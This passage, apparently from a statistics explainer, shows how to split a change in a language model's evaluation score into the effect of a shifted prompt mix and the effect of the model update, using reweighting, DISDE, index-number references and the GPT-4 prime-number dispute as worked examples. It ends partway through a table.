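If some kinds of prompt reached only the new version, a regression on the old version's records still gives a counterfactual mean, but only by extrapolating the fitted line to prompts the old version never received. Nothing in the output shows that this has happened.

In the earlier example, the only feature was prompt length, measured in hundreds of words. The old version's line was 90 − 4 × length, and the new version's was 91 − 3 × length. The average prompt grew from 400 to 600 words, and the score fell from 74% to 73%. Now suppose that the old version rejected any prompt of more than 1,000 words, while the new version has no limit. Of the new prompts, 80% are within the old limit and average 350 words, and the other 20% average 1,600 words.

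The line predicts that the old version would succeed on 90 − 4 × 16 = 26% of the 1,600-word prompts. But success might instead level off at 50% after 1,000 words. The old version's records fit both assumptions equally well, and the split depends heavily on which one is right.

| Old version's success rate on the 1,600-word prompts | Counterfactual mean | Due to the mix | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
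| 0% (every one fails) | 60.8% | −13.2 | +12.2 |
| 26% (the line continues) | 66.0% | −8.0 | +7.0 |
| 50% (no further fall after 1,000 words) | 70.8% | −3.2 | +2.2 |
| 100% (every one succeeds) | 80.8% | +6.8 | −7.8 |

The top and bottom rows are bounds whatever the old version would have done, as long as the line is right for shorter prompts. They are 20 points apart because 20% of the new prompts have no counterpart among the old ones. If only 2% had none, the bounds would be 2 points apart and the problem would hardly matter.

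The top row is also correct if we count a rejected prompt as a failure, which is reasonable. The old version's success rate on long prompts is then zero by definition, and accepting them is part of the new version's improvement. We can't tell from the records how well the old version would have handled long prompts without the limit.

Fortin and colleagues' overlap condition requires that, for every combination of characteristics, the probability of belonging to either group is above 0 and below 1. They give the example of comparing wages in 1980 and 2000, where many of the information technology jobs in 2000 had no counterpart in 1980. Similarly, when a company starts to accept file uploads, prompts that include a file have no counterpart among its earlier prompts.

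Each split requires overlap in only one direction. With the old version as the reference, every kind of new prompt needs a counterpart among the old ones. Using the new version as the reference requires the reverse, that every kind of old prompt has a counterpart among the new ones. This condition holds here because the new version also answered prompts of under 1,000 words. The split is then −6.0 for the mix and +5.0 for the model, without extrapolation.

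Another option is to report the unmatched prompts separately. Fortin and colleagues describe a method by Ñopo (2008) that splits a gap into four parts. Two are the mix and model parts for the region that both groups share, and the other two cover each group's unmatched members. In the example, the new version scores 80.5% on the prompts within the old limit and 73% overall, so the long prompts account for −7.5 points. Among the shorter prompts, the average length fell from 400 words to 350, which adds 2.0 points at the old version's rate, and the change in the model adds 4.5. The old prompts all have counterparts, so the part for unmatched old prompts is zero, and the total is again −1.0. The model part of +4.5 is smaller than the straight line's estimate of +7.0, but it uses only prompts in the length range that both versions answered.

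### Looking for gaps

With a table of categories, the evaluator can check overlap by counting the old and new prompts in each cell. A cell with new prompts but no old ones has no old success rate to apply, and a rate based on three old prompts is very unreliable. For a numeric feature such as length, the evaluator can compare the old and new ranges and then count the prompts in each band.

These checks become less useful as the list of features grows. Both versions may have received coding prompts and prompts in Japanese, but only the new version may have received coding prompts in Japanese. Small differences also compound across features. Suppose that a prompt can have any of 20 unrelated features, and that each one appears in 50% of old prompts and 60% of new ones. A prompt with all 20 is then about 38 times (1.2²⁰) as common in the new set. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional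 covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that the more features an analyst includes, the more alike the two groups must be on average for overlap to hold. But including more features also makes it more plausible that prompts with the same features are equally hard.

To check all the features at once, the evaluator can pool the two sets of prompts and train a classifier to predict which set each prompt came from. In the three-category example, with equal numbers from each period, a simple question has a 37.5% chance of being a new prompt, a coding problem 50% and a long task 67%. All are far from 0 and 100%, so overlap is good. Even the best possible classifier would guess the period correctly only 60% of the time. If the classifier gave some prompts a 99% chance of being new, the evaluator should read a sample of them to find out what the old version never received.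 Tigre and Souto (2026) use such a classifier in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* to check whether a panel of customers simulated by a language model covers a company's real customers.

The classifier should use the same features as the decomposition. A classifier that reads the full text might identify new prompts by the name of a recently launched product, even though the name may be unrelated to difficulty. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes how irrelevant words can push the estimated probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the features that matter overlap well. A full-text classifier can still help the evaluator find missed features.

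*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) adds a second classifier, which uses the outcome as well as the inputs. If knowing whether the answer succeeded doesn't help identify the period, performance on prompts with given features hasn't changed. The resulting measure is exactly zero when only the inputs have shifted, no matter how far. It could serve as a test for any change in the model, but it doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

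### How far real prompts shift

An evaluator can also measure how similar two collections of text are without choosing any features. MAUVE, for example, represents each text as a list of numbers, groups similar texts together and compares how common each group is in the two collections. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the collections are more alike.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied MAUVE to the opening prompts of about 479,000 WildChat conversations classified as English. They call their framework LENS.

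| Prompts compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random samples of the whole collection | 0.96 |
| Groups of users, by when they joined and how much they wrote | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later periods, within about a year | 0.54 |
| Regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo | 0.05 |

The prompts drifted further apart as the time between them grew. In a small sample the researchers read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. They chose those examples to represent the shift, so the typical change was probably less striking. The figure for regions is surprisingly low, which may be partly due to language, since one of the paper's examples from Paris is in French despite the English filter.

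These results are a good reason to expect the prompt mix to change between two releases, especially if the new version reaches new countries first. But an evaluator can't use a MAUVE of 0.54 to work out how many points the change moves a score, because two collections can differ greatly in topic and hardly at all in difficulty. The measured shift also depends on the method. The researchers also tried measuring how well a model trained on earlier prompts predicted later ones, but this barely distinguished real shifts from random samples.

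Seegmiller and Preum also report an average loss rate of 73% for models fine-tuned on prompts and answers from one period, user group or region and tested on prompts from another. The loss rate is the share of comparisons these models lost to the same base models fine-tuned on data that matched the test, with GPT-4o as the judge. For shifts over time, they lost 44% and won 37%, so the high average comes mostly from shifts between user groups and regions. The study used three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It does not show a fall in the quality of deployed models or measure the difference between successive versions of a frontier model.

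### Comparing both versions on a shared mix

When overlap is only partial, an evaluator can compare the versions on a mix that gives most weight to prompts common in both sets. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this in a method they call DISDE, for "distribution shift decomposition". With w₀ and w₁ as the old and new shares of a kind of prompt, its share of the shared mix is proportional to

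w₀ × w₁ / (w₀ + w₁)

This is zero for any kind of prompt that is missing from either set. For the three-category example it gives

| Kind of prompt | Share, old | Share, new | w₀ × w₁ / (w₀ + w₁) | Share, shared mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 50% | 30% | 0.188 | 39.8% |
| Coding | 30% | 30% | 0.150 | 31.9% |
| Long tasks | 20% | 40% | 0.133 | 28.3% |

On the shared mix, the old version would score 69.5% and the new version 77.1%. The difference in scores then has three parts:

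- from the old mix to the shared mix, using the old version: 69.5 − 74 = −4.5
- from the old version to the new one, on the shared mix: 77.1 − 69.5 = +7.6
- from the shared mix to the new mix, using the new version: 73 − 77.1 = −4.1

The total is −1.0. The model effect of +7.6 lies between the +6.4 and +9.0 from the two ordinary splits, and the calculation doesn't require estimating either version's score on prompts it never received. In the length example, the 1,600-word prompts would have no weight in the shared mix, so their effect would be counted entirely in the step from the shared mix to the new one.

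Cai and colleagues mention other formulas for the shared mix, such as taking the smaller of the two shares for each kind of prompt, and found that their conclusions weren't very sensitive to the choice of formula. In the three-category example, using the smaller share changes the model part from +7.6 to +7.5.

With many features, the weights come from a classifier. If the two sets are the same size, each old prompt's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the new set, and each new prompt's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the old set. Sets of different sizes need a correction. The weighted average of the old results estimates the 69.5, and that of the new results estimates the 77.1. No weight can exceed 1, so a few unusual prompts can't dominate either average.

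Cai and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. They trained it in West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%. Moving from West Virginia's population to the shared population accounted for 0.78 points of the loss, and moving from there to Maryland's population accounted for 1.35. The other 6.29 points, with a standard error of about 1, came from a difference between the states in how people's recorded characteristics relate to employment. The researchers deliberately created this difference by leaving education out of the data. When they retrained the model with education included, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

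In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, which created a severe lack of overlap. The method attributed 17.21 points of lost accuracy to the step from the shared population to the general one, and the other two parts were close to zero.

DISDE compares one model on two datasets, so an evaluator comparing two versions of a model has to reinterpret its parts. In the census example, the model stayed the same and the middle part measured a change in the world. With two versions, the middle part measures the change of model, along with anything else that altered results on prompts with the same features. The arithmetic still works because it uses only the average result for each kind of prompt in each dataset, and those averages can come from different models. But Cai and colleagues' advice no longer applies. They treat a large final part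 as a sign that the model needs more training data of an unfamiliar kind. With two versions, a large final part means only that the new version does worse on prompts the old one rarely received.

Tigre and Souto have already adapted DISDE in a similar way. They compare answers from simulated customers with answers from real people, so their two sets of results also come from different sources. A simulated panel can represent the wrong customers or give the wrong answers for the right customers, and reweighting can correct only the first problem.

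### Reweighting the old results

The shared mix doesn't give the counterfactual mean for the new mix. To estimate that without a regression, an evaluator can reweight the old version's results until its prompts resemble the new ones. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux introduced this approach to wage decompositions in 1996. It has three steps:

1. Pool the two sets of prompts and fit a model of the probability that a prompt is new, given its features.
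2. Give each old prompt the weight (probability new / probability old) × (number of old prompts / number of new prompts).
3. Take the weighted average of the old version's results.

In the three-category example, the weights are 0.6 for simple questions, 1 for coding and 2 for long tasks. The old version had 450, 210 and 80 successes in 1,000 prompts, so the counterfactual mean is

(0.6 × 450 + 1 × 210 + 2 × 80) / 1,000 = 64%

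This matches the table and the regression. Reweighting needs a good model of which prompts are new, but no assumption about how success depends on length or any other feature. The same weights work for every other measure on those prompts, such as the median response time or the refusal rate. Fortin and colleagues recommend reweighting for the overall split, even when only the average matters.

Reweighting is unreliable when a few answers have very large weights. If long tasks had made up 1% of the old prompts instead of 20%, each would have a weight of 40, and ten graded answers would determine 40% of the counterfactual mean. With a success rate of 40%, those ten answers alone would add a standard error of about 6 points. Fortin and colleagues cite two simulation studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether reweighting performs especially badly on such data. Either way, the evaluator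 should check the largest weights before trusting the result.

The regression and the reweighting are more alike than they seem. Kline (2011), in *Oaxaca-Blinder as a Reweighting Estimator*, proves that the regression's counterfactual mean is itself a weighted average of the old results. Its weights follow a straight line in the features. Suppose that the old prompts in the length example have a variance of 5, which is a standard deviation of about 224 words. The weight on an old prompt is then

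1 + (6 − 4) × (length − 4) / 5

A 1,000-word prompt has a weight of 3.4 and a 100-word prompt has a weight of −0.2. Because the second weight is negative, an extra success on a 100-word prompt lowers the estimate of how well the old version would have done on the new mix. Kline treats frequent negative weights as a sign that the straight line fits the true weights poorly.

If there is overlap, the regression gives the right answer when either success or the odds that a prompt is new is a straight-line function of the features. Statisticians call this double robustness. Without overlap, the regression is right only if success is a straight-line function of the features, which is why the 26% in the first table deserves so little trust.

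Kline also tested both methods against a randomized experiment on a job-training program. In the experiment, the program raised men's earnings by about $1,794. Replacing the control group with a comparison group from a general survey gave an unadjusted difference of −$635. Reweighting changed the estimate to $1,440, and the regression changed it to $1,701. Both adjustments removed most of the error, but the standard errors were over $800, so this is weak evidence for preferring the regression.

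An evaluator can combine the two methods by adding the weighted average of the regression's errors to its prediction:

counterfactual mean = average prediction for the new prompts + weighted average of (actual − predicted) for the old prompts

In the earlier example of coding prompts in other languages, the additive regression gave 67.5%, but the table's success rates gave 66.0%. The regression's errors in the four cells were −7.5, +7.5, +7.5 and −7.5 points, and the reweighting doubles the relative weight of the last cell. Adding the weighted average error of −1.5 points brings the estimate down to 66.0%. The size of the correction is a warning that the regression has the wrong shape.

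### Right-or-wrong scores and flexible models

When each answer is scored right or wrong, a straight line can predict a success rate below 0 or above 100%. A logistic regression avoids this by fitting a line to the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. With only one set of category indicators, the choice of regression makes no difference, because both reproduce the success rate in each category. The choice matters for numeric features, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 100%, or when the two prompt mixes are far apart.

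With a logistic regression, the analyst has to make a prediction for each new prompt and then average the predictions. Putting the average features into the equation works for a straight line but gives the wrong answer here. Suppose the old version's log-odds of success are 3 − 0.4 × length, with length in hundreds of words, and that half the new prompts have 200 words and half have 1,000. The predicted success rates are 90% and 27%, so the counterfactual mean is 58%. The prediction for a prompt of average length, 600 words, is 65%.

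The S-shaped curve doesn't fix a lack of overlap. The line 90 − 4 × length predicts 26% for the 1,600-word prompts, while a logistic curve with the same level and slope at 400 words predicts 19%. The curve's predictions will always look plausible because they can't fall below zero, which may make the lack of overlap harder to notice.

Flexible learners, such as random forests and neural networks, can find bends and interactions that the evaluator didn't think to include, but they can also fit the noise in the old results. The usual remedy is to fit the learner on one part of the data, predict the rest, and swap the parts. Double machine learning combines this with the error correction above, using one learner to predict success and another to predict which set a prompt belongs to. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) applies it to the unexplained gap between men's and women's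 wages.

Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, warn that limited overlap is a more serious problem with flexible methods. A flexible learner can use many features to separate the two groups almost perfectly, and this produces extreme weights. Its predictions beyond the data are no safer. For example, a random forest would give the 1,600-word prompts roughly the 50% success rate of the longest prompts the old version answered. Flachaire and Picard show that we can avoid both problems by using a reference that blends the two groups' outcomes according to how common each kind of member is, but this tends to shrink the unexplained part.

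Even with flexible models, the parts still depend on the reference and can change sign when it changes. Flexible models also can't adjust for difficulty that the features don't capture. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) similarly argues that standard adjustments for shifts in text data handle only the observed part of a shift.

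### Misattribution by functional decompositions

A linear regression has one coefficient per feature, so it is easy to compare how two versions respond to length. A random forest has no such coefficients, so analysts often use a functional decomposition, which rewrites the forest's predictions as the sum of a constant, a separate effect for each feature, and interactions between features. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows that two popular kinds, functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects, can indicate a change in the model when only the prompts have changed.

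The error arises because these methods centre each feature's effect on the data at hand, so that it averages zero there. Suppose that the model didn't change at all, and that its success rate is 90 − 4 × length in both periods. The average length rises from 400 to 600 words. Functional ANOVA writes the same line in two ways:

old period: 74 − 4 × (length − 4)

new period: 66 − 4 × (length − 6)

To find the change in the model, the analyst compares the pieces on the old prompts, which average 400 words. The length effect averages 0 in the old version of the formula and −4 × (4 − 6) = +8 in the new one, so the model appears to have become 8 points better at handling length, while the constant appears to have fallen by 8 points. The two errors cancel, so the total change in the model is correctly zero, but the breakdown by feature shows an improvement and a decline that never happened.

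This error is common. When the features are unrelated and their effects add up, functional ANOVA avoids it only if each effect has the same average in both populations. Length, for example, would have to contribute the same amount to the average prediction in both periods, and a change in the prompt mix tends to prevent that.

Centring both periods' effects on the same fixed mix removes the error. If both formulas use 400 words as the centre, they are identical and every difference is zero. But the fixed mix has to consist of prompts that both versions answered. Quintero and colleagues note that one older form of functional ANOVA avoids misattribution by using an even spread over all possible feature values, but it may then rely on a learner's predictions where the learner had no training data. The shared mix of Cai and colleagues looks like a sensible compromise, since it is the same for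 both versions and excludes prompts that only one of them received.

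## Choosing which version serves as the reference

In the three-category example, the change in the model contributes +9.0 points if the old version is the reference and +6.4 if the new version is. The difference of +2.6 is the interaction. Collecting more data wouldn't make the two figures agree, because they measure the improvement on different prompts. The decomposition uses the reference version's success rates to measure the effect of the change in mix, so it has to use the other version's mix to measure the effect of the change in the model. Taking the old version as the reference therefore means comparing the two models on the new prompts, not the old ones.

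The name "index number problem" comes from the measurement of inflation. Suppose that last year a household bought 10 loaves at $2 and 10 steaks at $10. This year steaks cost $15 and loaves still cost $2, so it buys 16 loaves and 6 steaks. Prices have risen by 42% if we use last year's quantities, as a Laspeyres index does, and by 33% if we use this year's, as a Paasche index does. If success rates correspond to prices and shares of prompts to quantities, +6.4 is the Laspeyres figure and +9.0 is the Paasche figure. Shoppers usually buy less of the goods whose prices rose most, which makes the Paasche figure lower. In the evaluation it is higher, because users sent more of the prompts on which the model had improved most.

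### When the choice matters

The interaction is zero if the prompt mix is the same for both versions, or if the new version improved by the same number of percentage points on every kind of prompt, since it would then gain that many points on any mix. Halving the failure rate everywhere doesn't meet the second condition, because it would raise a success rate of 90% to 95% but one of 40% to 70%. The two references would then disagree if the mix changed.

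Unequal shifts can also cancel. Suppose coding prompts in the three-category example had lost 13 percentage points of traffic, with 7 going to simple questions and 6 to long tasks. The interaction multiplies each change in share by the improvement on that kind of prompt and adds the results, so it would have been 0.07 × 2 − 0.13 × 8 + 0.06 × 15 = 0.

With 1,000 graded prompts from each period, the estimated interaction of +2.6 has a standard error of about 1.0, so the two references probably give different decompositions. When the interaction is small compared with its standard error, the choice of reference matters less than the sample size.

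A bigger worry is that a part may change sign when the reference changes. The model part can do so only if the new version is better on some kinds of prompt and worse on others, so that it scores higher than the old version on one mix and lower on the other. The mix part can do so only if one version scores higher on the new mix than on the old mix and the other version scores lower. Neither can happen in the three-category example, because the new version is better in every category and both versions do worse on long tasks than on simple questions.

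### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

A 2023 argument about GPT-4 shows how much the choice of prompt mix can change a conclusion. That July, three researchers reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognizing prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version answered correctly on 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version on 2.4%.

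But the correct answer to all 500 questions was "yes". A later version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. Across all 1,000 questions, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

Both versions answered the same questions in each test, so each fall was entirely due to the model. The tests disagree about its size because they contain different shares of primes. If the rates on primes were the same in both tests, the rates on composites must have been

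March: 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4%

June: 2 × 51.1 − 2.4 = 99.8%

The paper's confusion matrix, a table of given answers against correct ones, confirms the June figures. June GPT-4 correctly called composites composite in 49.9% of all 1,000 questions and wrongly called primes composite in 48.8%. Since each kind makes up half the test, those are 99.8% of the composites and 97.6% of the primes. (The paper gives the sum of 49.9 and 48.8 as 99.7%, which appears to be a slip for 98.7%.)

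June GPT-4 was therefore much worse on primes and much better on composites, and which version scores higher depends on the mix.

| Share of primes in the test | March | June | June minus March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| 23.6% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 0.0 |
| 11% | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 |
| 0% | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 |

About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so the fourth row shows what an evaluator would have expected from numbers picked at random. June GPT-4 scores 15.7 points higher in that row, but this isn't evidence of mathematical skill, because a program that always answered "composite" would also have scored 89%.

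Now suppose an evaluator had tested the March version on random whole numbers and the June version on the half-and-half test. The score would have fallen by 22.3 points, from 73.4% to 51.1%.

| | Due to the mix | Due to the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version as reference | +10.6 | −32.9 | −22.3 |
| June version as reference | −38.0 | +15.7 | −22.3 |

Both parts change sign when the reference changes from March to June, though all four numbers are correct. With March as the reference, the questions got easier and the model got worse, while using June gives the opposite result.

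Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, reached a different view of the March version by testing different composites. They used 500 numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" on these numbers, while June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the default guess had changed.

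The two sets of results are compatible. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have no factor below 30, so a random sample contains few of them. March GPT-4 could recognize 16,450 as composite because it is even, and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. If the composites had been as hard as Narayanan and Kapoor's, March GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on them instead of 70.4%, and the break-even share of primes would have been about half instead of a quarter. "Composite" is too broad a category for this comparison because it hides differences in difficulty.

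Something was still lost between March and June. On the test by Chen and colleagues, March GPT-4 could tell primes from composites much of the time, whereas June GPT-4 gave almost every number the same answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June, when the average response fell from 638 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced that change too. They disputed whether it showed a loss of capability, which a test made up only of primes couldn't settle.

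### Averages and pooled regressions

Economists have proposed several references that lie between the two groups. Most of them started as attempts to describe the wages that everyone would receive if there were no discrimination. Oaxaca had offered two possibilities, that women's pay structure would apply to men or that men's would apply to women. Cotton (1988), in *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials*, quotes this choice in a study of the gap between black and white workers. Later proposals blend the two structures. With λ as the weight on the new version, a blended reference has the success rates

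reference rate = λ × r₁ + (1 − λ) × r₀

and the model part becomes

(1 − λ) × (improvement on the new mix) + λ × (improvement on the old mix)

Setting λ to 0 makes the old version the reference, and setting it to 1 makes the new version the reference. Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, list the main alternatives:

- Reimers sets λ to one half, a simple average of the two versions.
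- Cotton sets λ to the new version's share of all the observations.
- Neumark, and Oaxaca and Ransom, fit one regression to the pooled data from both groups and use its coefficients.
- Fortin and Jann do the same, but add an indicator for the group to the regression.

With 1,000 prompts from each version, the three-category example gives these results.

| Reference | Due to the mix | Due to the model |
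|---|---|---|
| Old version | −10.0 | +9.0 |
| New version | −7.4 | +6.4 |
| Simple average (also Cotton's, since the samples are equal) | −8.7 | +7.7 |
| Pooled, no version indicator | −8.2 | +7.2 |
| Pooled, with version indicator | −8.6 | +7.6 |

The simple average gives the same split as Kitagawa's two-part form. Giesecke and Jann find it appealing because it treats rates and mixes alike. Its model part is the improvement in success rates, weighted by the average of the two mixes (40% simple questions, 30% coding and 30% long tasks). Its mix part is the change in shares, weighted by each prompt type's average success rate. No other blend uses the simple average for both parts. This split is also the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, which averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Here there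 are only two orders, mix first or model first.

Price statisticians have similar reasons for averaging. The IMF's *Basic Index Number Theory* argues for the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, known as the Fisher index. The Fisher index suits ratios, but an evaluator is splitting a difference. *Index Number Theory Using Differences Rather Than Ratios* (Diewert, 2005) describes a version for differences that Bennet and Montgomery began in the 1920s. Bennet's formula multiplies each price change by the average of the old and new quantities. In the three-category example, this again gives +7.7.

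The pooled regression without an indicator counts some of the change in the model as a change in the mix, which is a more serious fault than being arbitrary. This is clearest when every success rate rises by the same amount, because the correct split then doesn't depend on the reference.

| Kind of prompt | Share, old | Share, new | Success rate, old version | Success rate, new version | Pooled rate |
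|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 50% | 30% | 80% | 90% | 83.75% |
| Coding | 30% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 65.0% |
| Long tasks | 20% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 36.7% |

Both versions score 64%, and the correct parts are −10 points for the mix and +10 points for the model. In the pooled data, most of the simple questions come from the old version, which pulls their pooled rate towards the old 80%, while most of the long tasks come from the new version, which pulls their rate towards the new 40%. The pooled gap between simple questions and long tasks is therefore 47.1 points instead of 50, so the mix part is 0.20 × (−47.1) = −9.4 points and the model part is +9.4 points.

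The missing 0.6 points are 5.8% of the improvement. When the improvement is the same on every prompt, that percentage is the R² of a regression that predicts which version answered from the prompt features. It is small here because the kind of prompt is a weak predictor of the version. If a long list of features explained half the variation in version, half the improvement would be counted as a change in the prompt mix.

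Giesecke and Jann describe the same fault in wage studies, where part of the gap between men and women ends up explained by gender itself. In their German survey data for 2015, the gap in log wages is 0.205. The explained part is 0.090 at men's coefficients and 0.074 at women's, but 0.095 in the pooled regression, which is higher than either. Adding an indicator for sex lowers it to 0.082, between the two. Likewise, adding an indicator for the version restores the split of −10 and +10 in the constructed example.

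### Group sizes during a gradual rollout

The indicator fixes the leak, but it adds a dependence on how many prompts each version answered. In the pooled regression with an indicator, the model part is simply the indicator's coefficient. Słoczyński (2018), in *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions*, shows that this coefficient is a weighted average of the effects on the two groups, and that the smaller group gets the larger weight. In a typical case it is roughly

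(old version's share of prompts) × (improvement on the new mix) + (new version's share of prompts) × (improvement on the old mix)

In one of Słoczyński's examples, black children make up about 14% of a sample of American kindergartners. After adjustment for family background, the regression estimate of the gap in autumn maths scores is 0.068 standard deviations. This is close to the average gap for children with black children's characteristics, 0.051, but well below the average gap over all the children, 0.113.

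Now suppose that a company releases the new version gradually. Throughout the rollout, users of the new version send the new mix and everyone else sends the old mix. At three points in the rollout, the evaluator fits the pooled regression with an indicator.

| New version's share of prompts | Pooled regression with indicator | Average improvement over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +8.8 | +6.5 |
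| 50% | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +6.5 | +8.9 |

The estimated improvement shrinks from 8.8 to 6.5 points as the rollout proceeds, although neither model has changed and each group still sends the same prompts. Meanwhile, the average improvement over all the prompts the company receives grows, because more of them come from the group that the new version helps most. An evaluator who tracked the estimate might wrongly conclude that the new version's advantage was shrinking.

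Cotton's weights have the same tendency, giving +8.9 at the start and +6.5 at the end. Słoczyński proves that to get the average over all prompts, an analyst has to reverse the weights and set λ to the old version's share. This gives the less common version more influence over the reference because each version's success rates are used to predict results on the other version's prompts. If 95% of the prompts went to the old version, the analyst mostly needs to know how the new version would have done on them.

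People probably often read the coefficient on a "new version" indicator as the improvement for the average user. That reading is nearly right in the middle of a rollout, but in this example it can be off by more than two points at either end. An evaluator can avoid this error by fitting a separate regression for each version and explicitly choosing a prompt mix.

### How often the sign changes

Quintero and colleagues tested how often the two references lead to opposite conclusions. They decomposed the difference between men's and women's in-hospital death rates, using records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The features were age, type of unit, and measurements at admission such as heart rate and temperature. They repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients, using five kinds of model. These included XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and TabPFN, a neural network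 trained in advance to make predictions from tables.

| Model | Subsets where either part changed sign | Of these, significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

With TabPFN, more than half the subsets had at least one part of the decomposition whose sign depended on the reference. However, a sign change counted as significant even if only one of the two estimates differed clearly from zero, so the other could be negligible. Also, 100 of the 139 subsets were random samples of the same patients, so they overlap heavily and aren't independent evidence.

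One of the two significant cases for linear regression shows how the reversal arises. Among 816 patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition accounted for +2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference, but −0.7 points, which was not significant, with men as the reference. The men were about four years older on average, and each extra year added 0.39 points to the risk of death in the women's regression but almost nothing in the men's. The men also had slightly higher temperatures, and higher temperature was associated with a lower risk in the men's regression and a slightly higher risk in the women's.

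The sign of the unexplained part can depend on the reference even without noise. Quintero and colleagues construct an example with no sampling error, in which blood pressure depends on body mass index (BMI). The two groups' lines are 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI and 100.0 + 1.4 × BMI, with average BMIs of 25 and 27. The lines cross at 26, between the two averages, so the first group has the higher blood pressure at one average and the lower at the other. The unexplained part is therefore −0.4 with one reference and +0.4 with the other. In the earlier example about prompt length, the lines 90 − 4 × length and 91 − 3 × length don't cross at any possible length, so the new version scores higher under both references.

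They also prove that reversals are common in theory. If the two groups differ on every feature and all coefficients are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on zero, the explained part changes sign in half of all cases. The unexplained part changes sign in more than 40% of cases even with a modest number of features, and this share approaches half as features are added.

Real coefficients are scattered less evenly. Linear regression produced a reversal in 27 of the 139 subsets, or 19%. Something that raises men's risk of death usually raises women's too, so the coefficients tend to have the same signs in both groups, which makes the explained part less likely to reverse. The unexplained part can't reverse if the differences in the intercept and in the effects of the features all favour the same group. That was true of 182 of 400 comparisons in American census data, but of none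 in the hospital data.

In the census data, linear regression gave reversals in 35 of 217 income comparisons and 60 of 183 health insurance comparisons. A more flexible method, again based on decision trees, gave 29 reversals for income. Flexible models reversed more often in the hospital data, but this result suggests that the pattern may not be general.

For successive versions of a language model, the mix part seems less likely to change sign than the model part. Two versions will usually score low on the same kinds of prompt, and GPT-4's switch from answering "prime" to answering "composite" was unusual. But an update often raises scores on some prompts and lowers them on others, as Cacioli found for Llama and Qwen, and then the old version scores higher on some mixes.

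*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* suggests how common such crossings are between different models. Its BenchHub collection contains 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks, labelled by subject and skill. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs (about 31 of 105) ranked in one order on science questions and the opposite order on art and sports questions. For each of those pairs, the model that scores higher on a test combining the two subjects depends on each subject's share of the questions.

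The researchers also drew 1,000-item tests with four different mixes, two of which copied the subject mixes of existing evaluations, including Chatbot Arena. The average model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points across the mixes in English and by 5.0 in Korean. These changes in mix are realistic, and their effects are large enough to reverse a narrow lead, though much smaller than the 95-point swings in the prime-number case.

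### One number or two

Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report results for both references. They object to averaging the two because it can hide a disagreement. In the comparison of GPT-4 on random numbers and on the half-and-half test, the model parts of −32.9 and +15.7 average −8.6. Two estimates of −8.6 would give the same average, so a reader would assume a modest decline, although the model was far worse on one mix and far better on the other.

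They also object that the choice of weights in a blended reference may be hard to justify outside wage studies. In wage studies, a blend is at least meant to represent pay without discrimination, but other applications may have no similar target. This objection applies strongly to model versions, because the old and new versions are real systems and nobody can run a version halfway between them.

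The average is still useful because it doesn't depend on which version comes first, except that swapping them reverses the signs, and it leaves no interaction to explain. A dashboard with room for one number could reasonably show +7.7 in the three-category example, where the alternatives are +6.4 and +9.0 and the gap wouldn't change anyone's decision. The average shouldn't replace the two figures when they have different signs. Both figures come from the same success rates and shares, so reporting them takes one extra line.

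### Matching the mix to the decision

An evaluator with a particular decision to make can often choose the reference based on that decision, because it determines which prompts matter. Evaluators can use the three-category example to answer at least five different questions.

| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should we release the new version, given today's traffic? | Both versions on the old mix | +6.4 for releasing |
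| After the release, should we go back to the old version? | Both versions on the new mix | +9.0 for staying |
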